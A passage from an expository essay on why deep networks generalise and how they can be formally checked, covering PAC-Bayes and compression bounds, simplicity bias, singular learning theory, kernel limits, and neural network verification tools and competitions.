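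average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where the averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models h, and it measures how far training has moved the distribution. If Q consists of a single model to which P gave probability 2^(−b), it equals b ln 2, which almost recovers the description-length bound. Adding noise helps when a network still works with slightly altered weights, because it is then unnecessary to specify the weights precisely.

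*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters by training them to minimise the bound. According to a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this method guaranteed an error below about 17% on MNIST for a noisy network whose measured error was about 2.5%. By 2021, another group had lowered the guaranteed error for noisy networks on MNIST to about 2.3%, against a measured 1.4%.

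Compression bounds instead shorten the file. Lotfi, Finzi and Wilson (2023) used this approach in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to produce the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They started from LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them that is the product of two thin matrices. This reduces the number of values to store, but the bound on how often the model's most probable next token is wrong remained vacuous. It became non-vacuous when they also restricted the values in the thin matrices to a much smaller set of possible combinations, a method they call SubLoRA. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal object that compression this severe makes the language model substantially worse.

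The idea is easiest to see when what is learned is a short piece of text. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for prompts that would make Google's Gemini model recognise hate speech. They measured each prompt's length by how improbable it was under a language model, so a natural sentence counted as short. "Is this hate speech?" was about 25 bits long, while a prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics was about 120. The long prompt had the lower training error, 8.7% against 13.1%, but the short one had the lower test error, 11.2% against 14.1%. At 90% confidence, the bound guaranteed an error below 46.8% for the short prompt and was vacuous for the long one.

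In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended compression bounds to language models that learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters using ordinary LoRA, then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting far fewer numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the second model's final file, so training the first model adds nothing to the bound's penalty.

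The second model kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's accuracy. In mathematics, with about 456,000 training problems, the penalty for compression was about 7 or 8 points. By the description-length formula, a penalty of that size corresponds to a file of about a kilobyte or less.

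That kilobyte describes only the change to the model. It doesn't include the 4 billion starting weights, because the bound assumes they were fixed before anyone drew the training problems. That assumption would be wrong if the starting model had already learned from the same problems, which is hard to rule out for public datasets.

### Guaranteed and measured performance

Other recent methods avoid compressing the network that people want to use. Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler surrogate with a good bound, then count how often the two models disagree on examples without labels. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

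true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Göring and colleagues classify each held-out picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They combine the error of this vote with two rates of disagreement. The first is how often the vote differs from the network's prediction, and the second is how often the predictions of networks trained on part of the data differ from those of the network trained on all of it.

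Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal insert a sparse autoencoder into a language model. This small network rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound is based on the number of possible choices of features, whereas other bounds are based on the number of possible weights. They measure loss as the average bits of surprise per token, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

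| Source | Model and task | Measured | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Noisy network, MNIST | about 2.5% error | below about 17% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original network with a compressed surrogate, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% error | below 35.1% |
| Göring and colleagues | Original network, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% error | below 12.4% |
| Madras and colleagues | Prompt for detecting hate speech | 11.2% error | below 46.8% |
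| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B language model, web text | about 6.4 bits per token | below 13.6 (guessing gives 18.0) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed update to a 4-billion-parameter model, four domains | accuracy varies by domain | 6 to 11 points lower |

These bounds are much tighter than those based on the size of the weights. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a bound of that kind for the same CIFAR-10 network and got an error below 3.8 × 10^21 percent. The newer bounds are still looser than the one an ordinary test gives. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, enough to show with 95% confidence that the network Göring and colleagues studied has an error below 5%.

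Some of the tightest bounds are close to being tests themselves. The best guarantee that Bazinet and colleagues found for their CIFAR-10 network, 17.4%, came from training a surrogate on a random part of the data and checking it on the rest, without taking the surrogate's complexity into account. For the compressed surrogate in the table, they first trained a network on half of the available training data. The bound counted only the changes made after that, which took about 30 bytes. The researchers report that these changes improved the network only marginally, if at all, so nearly all the learning had happened in the first stage.

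### Does a bound explain success?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that bounds of this kind already explain the behaviour that makes deep learning look strange, including the success of networks with far more parameters than examples. Wilson proposes a "soft" preference, which allows every model but favours simpler ones among those that fit the data, whereas the older view was that a learner must be restricted to simple models. In terms of files, the format includes models of every size, and a network generalises if training finds one with a short file. The number of parameters then matters little, because a huge network can be stored in a short file.

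An older blog essay, *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, objects that a bound is a mathematical truth, so it makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. We could still use bounds to predict which of two networks will do better, but the essay reports a study in which many of the proposed complexity measures failed at this. Networks with higher complexity scores often had smaller gaps between training and test performance, when they should have had larger ones.

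Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* that many measures computed from trained networks are also fragile. A small change to the learning rate, or a switch to a slightly different version of gradient descent, can reverse the trend in a network's complexity score as the training data grow, even when it barely changes the network's performance. One of the most reliable PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to such changes, but it did not reflect differences in data complexity at all. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the functions that networks compute rather than their weights, did capture those differences. However, it is not computed from a particular trained network, so it is less useful for judging one.

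A bound can be correct even if its measure ranks networks poorly. The bound only limits error from above, so a network with a long file may still do very well. A measure can therefore appear in a correct theorem without being the cause of a network's success.

Wilson's position is strongest where the file is short. A kilobyte holds about 8,000 bits, so it can't store the answers to 456,000 mathematics problems, even at one bit each. The update Zhu and colleagues found must have improved the model in a way that applies to many problems. This is a principled reason to expect the improvement to carry over to new problems of the same kind. But it doesn't show what the model learned, which may be less impressive than mathematics. In the general knowledge domain, for example, an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a special box, so some of the gain may have come from learning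 the format.

The case for sparse features is weaker. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished language model would give a tighter guarantee, and defend their bound as an explanation based on the model's sparse use of features. But the set of features in their Gemma-2B calculation contained 15,985 of the 16,384 in the dictionary. There are relatively few ways to leave out only 399 features, and counting them exactly would reduce the penalty from 6.5 bits to about 2.2. A set containing the whole dictionary would incur no penalty, because there is only one such set. The size of the penalty is therefore poor evidence that sparsity makes the model generalise.

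Besides comparing scores, Göring and colleagues changed the quantity that their bound measures by adding a term to the loss that pushed pictures of the same class apart inside the network. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. However, the nearest-neighbour vote is itself a measure of performance on held-out pictures, so its fall alongside the network's own test accuracy is not very surprising. Göring and colleagues do not explain why training normally produces such an orderly arrangement, nor do compression bounds explain why it reaches solutions that can be stored in short files.

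### The same distribution

Every bound described here assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they don't, the bound doesn't apply, however short the model's description is. In the pictures of stars and moons, "top right or bottom left means star" is a very short rule with no training errors, so it could have a better bound than a longer rule based on shape. The bound would be correct for new pictures with the same arrangement, but it wouldn't cover pictures where the shapes have moved, and the rule fails on those.

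Zhu and colleagues note that their results do not carry over to a new domain without labelled examples from it. If such examples exist and nobody used them to choose the model, the penalty for complexity disappears and only Hoeffding's margin of error remains, so the guarantee for the new domain comes from an ordinary test on those examples.

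## Why training finds solutions that generalise

If a network has a short description, we have a reason to expect it to generalise, but that doesn't explain why training found such a network when many others would have fitted the same data. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians, among other questions, which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the training data.

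*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses a case small enough to count the possible functions. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones, and a function gives an answer of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^128 functions. Suppose a network learns the right answers to 64 of the strings. Then 2^64 functions, or about 18 billion billion, fit all its training data. Together they include every possible combination of answers to the other 64 strings, so on average they get half of those right. Only about one in 220 billion gets at least 58 right.

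A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing. Trained networks do much better when the correct function has some pattern, so something must steer them towards a tiny minority of the functions that fit the data. Most settings of the weights that fit the data could still generalise well, because a great many settings can compute the same function.

### Simple functions fill more of the space of weights

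In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied which functions a network computes before any training. Their network had seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They set its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and recorded the function it computed each time.

If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), and almost certainly none would have turned up twice, but some turned up many times. According to the formula fitted to their counts, the most common function took up about 1% of the settings, and the probabilities of different functions ranged over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were also simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten their lists of 128 answers. Such a method shrinks a list of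 128 zeros to almost nothing but hardly shortens a random list.

There is a mathematical reason why a complicated function can't be common. We can describe any function by describing the network and the way of drawing its weights, then identifying the function with a code that gives common functions short names. A function with probability P(f) needs a name of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If K(f) is the length of the function's shortest description and c covers the description of the network, then

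K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and so P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

This limits how common complicated functions can be, but it doesn't show that simple ones are common, or even that some functions are more likely than others, so the experiment was needed.

The preference for simplicity has to be very strong to be useful, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If a random network computes each one with probability about 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is roughly as likely to have one level of complexity as another. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the network is more likely to have complexity 100 than complexity 20, by a factor of 2^(0.2 × 80), or about 65,000.

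To see what training data add, suppose the correct function takes up 2^(−30) of the settings and complicated functions take up nearly all the rest. A complicated function that has nothing to do with the task matches 64 training answers with probability 2^(−64). If we throw out every setting that gets a training answer wrong, the correct function outweighs the complicated ones by 2^34, or about 17 billion. Without the preference for simplicity, the correct function would start with a share of only 2^(−128), and the complicated ones would outweigh it by 2^64. (This leaves out simple functions that are nearly correct, which are the likeliest mistakes.)

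This tendency is called simplicity bias. Earlier researchers had struggled to show that it caused good generalisation, because they couldn't change it much. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using networks with the function tanh in place of ReLU and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with strong and weak bias until both got all 64 training answers right. When the target was simple, the weakly biased networks made many more errors on the other 64 strings. When the target was very complicated, both did badly. Even with the weak bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as common as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

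Widening the range of starting weights may change more than simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this concern by predicting how complex the trained networks would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The product matched the main trends for both strong and weak bias. They saw the same decline in generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the full calculation was infeasible.

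These results come close to giving a principled reason, because they start from the architecture and the data and imply that networks should fail where the correct rule is complicated. However, simplicity is hard to define. A very short program can compute parity, yet transformers struggle to extend it to longer strings, so the relevant measure of simplicity must depend on the architecture. Simplicity bias can also lead to shortcuts, because a wrong rule may be simpler than the correct one, as it was in the pictures of stars and moons, where the correct rule was shape.

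### How much gradient descent adds

Training uses gradient descent rather than drawing weights at random until some fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks almost evenly among the weight settings that fit, and Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods gave similar results on many datasets.

Other tests gave conflicting results. One group drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Another group used simulation methods from molecular physics on larger datasets, and found that typical networks that fitted the data often generalised as well as trained ones or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict.

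They used networks whose 76,000 to 152,000 weights could each be only +1 or −1. Nobody can check every setting of so many weights, so they ran a random walk that steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed shows how many settings have each combination. They then compared the most common test accuracy among settings with no training errors to the accuracy of gradient descent. For their basic network on MNIST, the results were:

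| Training images | 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical setting that fits | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% |
| Gradient descent | 58.7% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

A typical setting of the weights that fits 600 images does much better than guessing, which would score 10%, even though a typical function that fits them does no better than guessing. Gradient descent scores 13.5 points higher than the typical setting. This gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all six combinations of network and dataset, though in one of them it grew between 300 and 600. The networks were small and had unusual weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would close with millions of images. The results suggest that the architecture explains much of the generalisation and that gradient descent improves on it.

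Pakman and colleagues also warn against treating "good solutions take up more room" as the basic explanation. Whether a solution is good depends on the test data, so this explanation comes close to restating that networks generalise. Simplicity bias does not have this problem because researchers can measure it without test data.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory makes the idea of room more precise. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After n examples, the probability of a setting with average loss L is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL). A group of similar settings can therefore have most of the probability either because their loss is low or because there are many of them.

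*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines a solution's learning coefficient, λ, through the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε decreases, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight doesn't affect the loss and the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½.

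In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much smaller, because many changes to the weights have no effect on the output. For example, if the weight leading out of a unit is zero, the weights leading into it don't matter. The weights can therefore usually vary more without hurting performance in a solution that uses few of the network's units than in one that needs every weight to be exact.

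With n examples, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum carry little probability. The room that remains is about n^(−λ), so the total probability around a solution is proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the full formula for free energy, including some smaller terms.

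Suppose one solution has λ = 60 and another has λ = 10 but a loss that is higher by 0.01. The simpler one wins as long as

0.01n < 50 ln n.

At 10,000 examples, the left side is 100 and the right side is about 461, so the simpler solution is favoured by a factor of e^361. The two sides are equal at about 54,500 examples. At 100,000, they are 1,000 and about 576, so the more accurate solution is favoured by a factor of e^424. The learner therefore switches almost completely from the simpler solution to the more accurate one when there is enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra complexity.

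The same formula gives the expected loss on new data. Free energy is also the total loss that a Bayesian learner runs up when it predicts the examples one at a time, so the increase from adding one more example is its expected loss on that example:

L + λ(ln(n + 1) − ln n) ≈ L + λ/n.

A low λ therefore means good generalisation, but the learner doesn't always favour the best predictor. In the example, the complex solution has the lower expected loss after about 5,000 examples, since 50/5,000 = 0.01. The learner still favours the simpler solution for the next 49,500 examples because of the lead that solution built up earlier.

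In practice, however, people train large networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss, because exact Bayesian learning would take far too much computation. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little reason to assume beforehand that such a method prefers solutions with low λ. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), experiments have confirmed the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to the stages seen in ordinary training is still a conjecture.

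*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) partly gets round this problem by treating the neighbourhood of a network's current weights as a small Bayesian model and sampling nearby weights. This lets researchers study the solution that training has reached, but it doesn't explain how training reached it.

### What very wide networks explain

Another approach follows gradient descent itself, in cases simple enough to solve. If the layers of a network are very wide, and the starting weights are scaled in the standard way, each weight barely moves during training. The many small movements still add up to a large change in the output. Simon and colleagues explain that we can then replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

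f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Training now depends on a single table of numbers, the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the answer to x. The kernel splits the training errors into separate patterns, each of which shrinks as e^(−κt), where κ is the strength of that pattern in the kernel and t is training time. By the time a pattern with κ = 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its starting size, one with κ = 0.01 is still at 95%. The network generalises well if the function it has to learn consists mostly of strong patterns. With the kernel and some facts about the data, theorists can predict its average test error quite accurately.

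The approximation also accounts for double descent. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Ordinary linear regression shows why. Take n examples with random inputs and p weights, and let gradient descent start from zero. The share of the test error that comes from noise in the labels, measured in multiples of the noise itself, is

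p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

With 100 examples, this gives:

| Weights | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With 100 weights and 100 examples, only one solution fits, and matching the noise distorts it. With 1,000 weights, infinitely many solutions fit. Gradient descent moves only in directions that appear in the training inputs, so it reaches the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise thinly. This also weakens the true pattern, unless that pattern lies in the directions along which the inputs vary most. A large model can therefore fit noisy labels exactly without much harm, but only when the data has this structure.

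Real networks learn features, which is the main thing this picture leaves out. In the straight-line approximation, the units inside the network respond to an input almost as they did before training. Theorists call this lazy training and often find that it needs more data than real networks do. Shrinking the network's output forces the weights to move further, which makes training "rich". Simon and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of 200 ReLU units that learns to imitate one with three. The weights hardly move when the network's output is scaled up, although the loss falls. When the output is scaled down, the weights grow and line up with the three units being imitated.

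Rich training is harder to solve, but removing the nonlinear steps from a deep network leaves a version that theorists can work out. The network then breaks its task into components and learns each at its own pace. In the simplest two-layer case, a component of strength a grows as

ds/dt = 2s(a − s),

where s is how much of it the network has learned. If s starts at 0.001, the network is halfway to a component of strength 10 at time 0.46 and halfway to one of strength 1 at time 3.5. It therefore picks up the strongest regularities first, which may help to keep noise out. Networks with their nonlinear steps in place often learn simple functions before complicated ones too, though no single theory covers them.

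In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) let the kernel change throughout training to try to cover networks that learn features. They divide the possible patterns of training error into those that produce a gradient, which the network learns from, and those that don't, which they call the reservoir. Errors in the reservoir never change the weights, so they can't affect the network's output on any test input.

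This is true almost by definition, but it covers only noise that the network has not fitted. The argument for noise that does reach the weights depends on training with small random batches of examples. A real regularity pushes the weights the same way in every batch, while chance patterns in individual batches push them in different directions. After 10,000 steps, one-unit pushes in the same direction add up to 10,000 units, while those in random directions typically add up to only about 100.

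For squared loss, Litman and Guo also prove that the changes in a network's training outputs exactly determine the changes in its test outputs. In their experiment, the kernel changed by as much as 4.8 times its original size, far beyond the lazy case, and the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes. But the formula uses the whole path that training took, including how each step affected the test outputs, so engineers can use it to account for a finished training run but not to predict whether a run will go well.

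### Deep learning as a search for short programs

A bolder hypothesis circulating among researchers at leading AI laboratories is that deep learning works because it is a practical way to search for short programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every program of b bits a weight of 2^(−b), discards those that contradict the data, and uses the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions to predict what comes next. Its total loss exceeds that of any computable method by at most an amount set by the length of that method's program. No computer can carry it out, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

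One argument for the hypothesis is that the functions networks learn must have some special structure. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function of d numbers with error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. For a 784-pixel image, with r = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is 10^392 parameters, vastly more than real networks use. Functions that a short series of simple steps can compute are a natural candidate, since a network of moderate size can represent them. The hypothesis would also explain why the same network generalises from true labels but memorises random ones, because no short program produces random labels. And researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside a few networks, such as small transformers trained on modular addition.

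Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge two gaps in it. One is how weights represent a program. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so we can gradually change the weights of a lookup table into those of a carrying program with no obvious point where one becomes the other. We also can't define the program by its answers, because both programs add two-digit numbers perfectly. Singular learning theory may help, because it describes how a network can gain or lose a part as weights start or stop mattering, even though the weights change continuously. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies the free energy formula to competing programs and finds that, when two fit equally well, the learner increasingly favours the one with the smaller λ, given enough data.

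The other gap is that nobody has explained how gradient descent could find a short program. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, too many to try them all, and gradient descent only measures the slope of the loss at the current parameters.

Vafa and colleagues' work on planetary orbits also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. A short program for the orbits exists, but their transformer predicted them almost perfectly without any sign of having found it. The algorithms that researchers have recovered from small networks show that training can find short programs, but not how often it does.

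### The dispute over a scientific theory

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, used an award speech at a leading machine learning conference to compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists had made progress in metallurgy and glassmaking while believing false theories. Rahimi thought this way of working was no longer good enough for systems used in health care and public debate. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that criticising methods for lacking a theory had once led researchers to abandon neural networks, although they worked. LeCun's examples are a good defence of building systems without a theory, but they don't answer Rahimi's worry about relying on those systems.

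Simon and colleagues think the theory is now emerging. They call it learning mechanics and expect it to resemble physics by predicting averages over many weights and examples without following each one. Their evidence comes from the solvable cases, the limiting behaviour of very large networks, and three lines of work that start from what people observe in practice.

The test loss of a large network falls as a power law in its size, the amount of training data and the computation used, so developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of large ones. Nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents from the data and the architecture.

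The step size also keeps gradient descent from settling in valleys of the loss that are too narrow. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. If h is greater than 2/η, each step lands farther from the bottom than the last. When researchers train networks on all the data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. This limit may be part of what gradient descent adds to simplicity bias. But curvature is an unreliable measure of simplicity. If we multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten, the network computes the same function, but the curvature of the loss changes.

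Theorists have also learned how to adjust training settings as networks grow. With the right scaling, the best step size for a narrow network is close to the best for a wide one, so engineers can tune it on the narrow network with less computation. Very different networks also often behave alike. For example, two kinds of image generator with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Such similarities suggest that generalisation is explained by features that all successful networks and datasets share. However, how similar two networks appear internally depends on the measure used, as it does when networks are compared with brains.

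Sceptics reply that most of this theory explains facts that people already knew. Its clearest practical success is a set of rules for scaling training settings, which engineers could have found by experiment or with much simpler models. Some critics go further and argue that researchers should study the structure of data instead, because theories of training have been of so little use to the builders of large language models. The no-free-lunch theorem gives some support to studying data, but it gives equal support to studying the learner. A system that cannot learn gains nothing from even the best dataset, so an explanation needs to cover both.

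The sceptics are right that the evidence in Simon and colleagues' paper does not yet fully support its title. But a theory that only explained known facts could still be useful if it showed which of them would hold for new architectures and data. The paper's supporters could best make their case by predicting an exponent or a failure that nobody had measured.

Even a complete theory of this kind would answer only some of our questions about a particular model. It might predict the model's test loss before anyone trained it, the order in which it would learn different regularities, and the kinds of data on which similar models should do badly. Simon and colleagues don't expect it to identify what the parts of a trained network mean, which they leave to researchers who study networks' internal workings.

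D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ImageNet networks with the same architecture, dataset and update rule. A theory based only on those three things would make the same prediction for every network. It could correctly predict their average accuracy, and perhaps even how widely they would differ on pixelated pictures, but not which one would do best on those pictures. To find that out, someone would have to test each network or examine its weights.

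## Formal checks on a network and on its answers

A network can pass a large random test and still fail on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered by an amount too small to notice. Because of such failures, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that networks need formal guarantees before they control cars or aircraft.

A very simple classifier shows why random tests miss these inputs. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. For one photograph, the total is 2. If we move every number up or down at random by one brightness step, or 1/255 of the full range, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by

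0.01 × √150,528 / 255 ≈ 0.015.

Someone who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all lower the total. It then falls by

0.01 × 150,528 / 255 ≈ 5.9,

and the answer flips. A random change would have to be about 130 times its typical size to do this, so sampling will practically never find one.

Attackers find the right directions in a real network by computing the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, rather than each weight as in training, and changing the pixels to increase the loss. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so ruling one out requires an argument that covers every permitted change at once.

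### Proving a property over a region

Formal verification starts with a network f, a set of inputs X and a property, and tries to settle whether

f(x) has the property for every x in X.

For example, X could contain every picture whose pixel values are all within 1/255 of those in a particular photograph, and the property could be that "dog" gets the highest score. A verification program returns "proved", "refuted" (with a counterexample) or "unknown", which often means it ran out of time.

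The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1,

where x can be anything from 0 to 1. The two units cancel, so y is always 0.1. Suppose we want to prove that y is positive. Interval propagation finds that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and y between −0.9 and 1.1. This range is valid, because it contains the true output, but it includes negative numbers, so the answer is "unknown". The method has lost track of the fact that both units have the same input.

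Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds on y. On a piece of width w, the method puts y between 0.1 − w and 0.1 + w, so eleven equal pieces are enough to prove that y is positive. But five inputs that each needed eleven pieces would give 161,051 combinations, and a network that takes even a small picture has thousands of inputs.

It is usually better to keep formulas instead of ranges. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so y = x − x + 0.1 = 0.1. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line describes it, but two lines can enclose it:

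x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives y ≤ 0.6. Swapping them gives y ≥ −0.4. This method, called linear relaxation, gives a range half as wide as the one from interval propagation. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and some verifiers adjust the slope separately for each unit to get the tightest result.

The range still includes negative numbers, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, both units output x. If x is negative, both output 0. Either way y = 0.1, which completes the proof.

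Splitting takes a lot of computation, because each unit that could be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, verifiers split one unit at a time, recompute the bounds, and drop any case in which the bounds already prove the property.

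### From aircraft to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, put off splitting a unit into cases for as long as possible, so it split units only occasionally. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) calls this lazy splitting. Reluplex treated the input and output of each unit as separate variables, let their values temporarily break the ReLU rule, and corrected those values as it searched for a counterexample.

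Researchers tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units, took five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and output one of five advisories. Reluplex proved, among other things, that a network would always report "clear of conflict" if the intruder was far enough away, and would never report it if the intruder was close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools could only verify networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

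Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished. The field's annual competition now allows less than two minutes for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone's motion is stable |
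| Sentence filter for chatbots | about 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advisory suits the situation |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every number changes by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The label stays the same under small changes |
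| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if chosen pixels change |

The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases produced 544 proofs.

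We can't conclude that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use, because participants propose the problems and vote on which belong in the main track, and the organisers limit the total time for most sets to six hours. The transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. VGGNet16 is much larger, but some of its problems change only one pixel, which leaves fewer units undecided. VGGNet16 is still about a thirtieth of the size of the 4-billion-parameter language model for which Zhu and colleagues calculated a generalisation bound.

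Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct if every number in the picture changed by up to 2/255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. By comparison, the network for which Göring and colleagues calculated a bound classified almost 96% correctly, but without any such proofs. Even on six of the specially trained networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

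Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth, and one for the winner. Some of the difficulty arises because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. A network very close to a boundary may therefore behave differently when run than it does in the proof.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is harder to catch, because someone has to find the counterexample that the verifier missed. The competition therefore includes synthetic problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Such checks matter for the second-place tool, because its two developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. The tool settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually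 to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier's code.

### Guarantees from noise

The proofs above require access to the weights, and they become harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by building a new classifier around the network. It makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs the network on each copy, and gives the most common answer.

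Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the new classifier's answer stays the same for every picture within a distance

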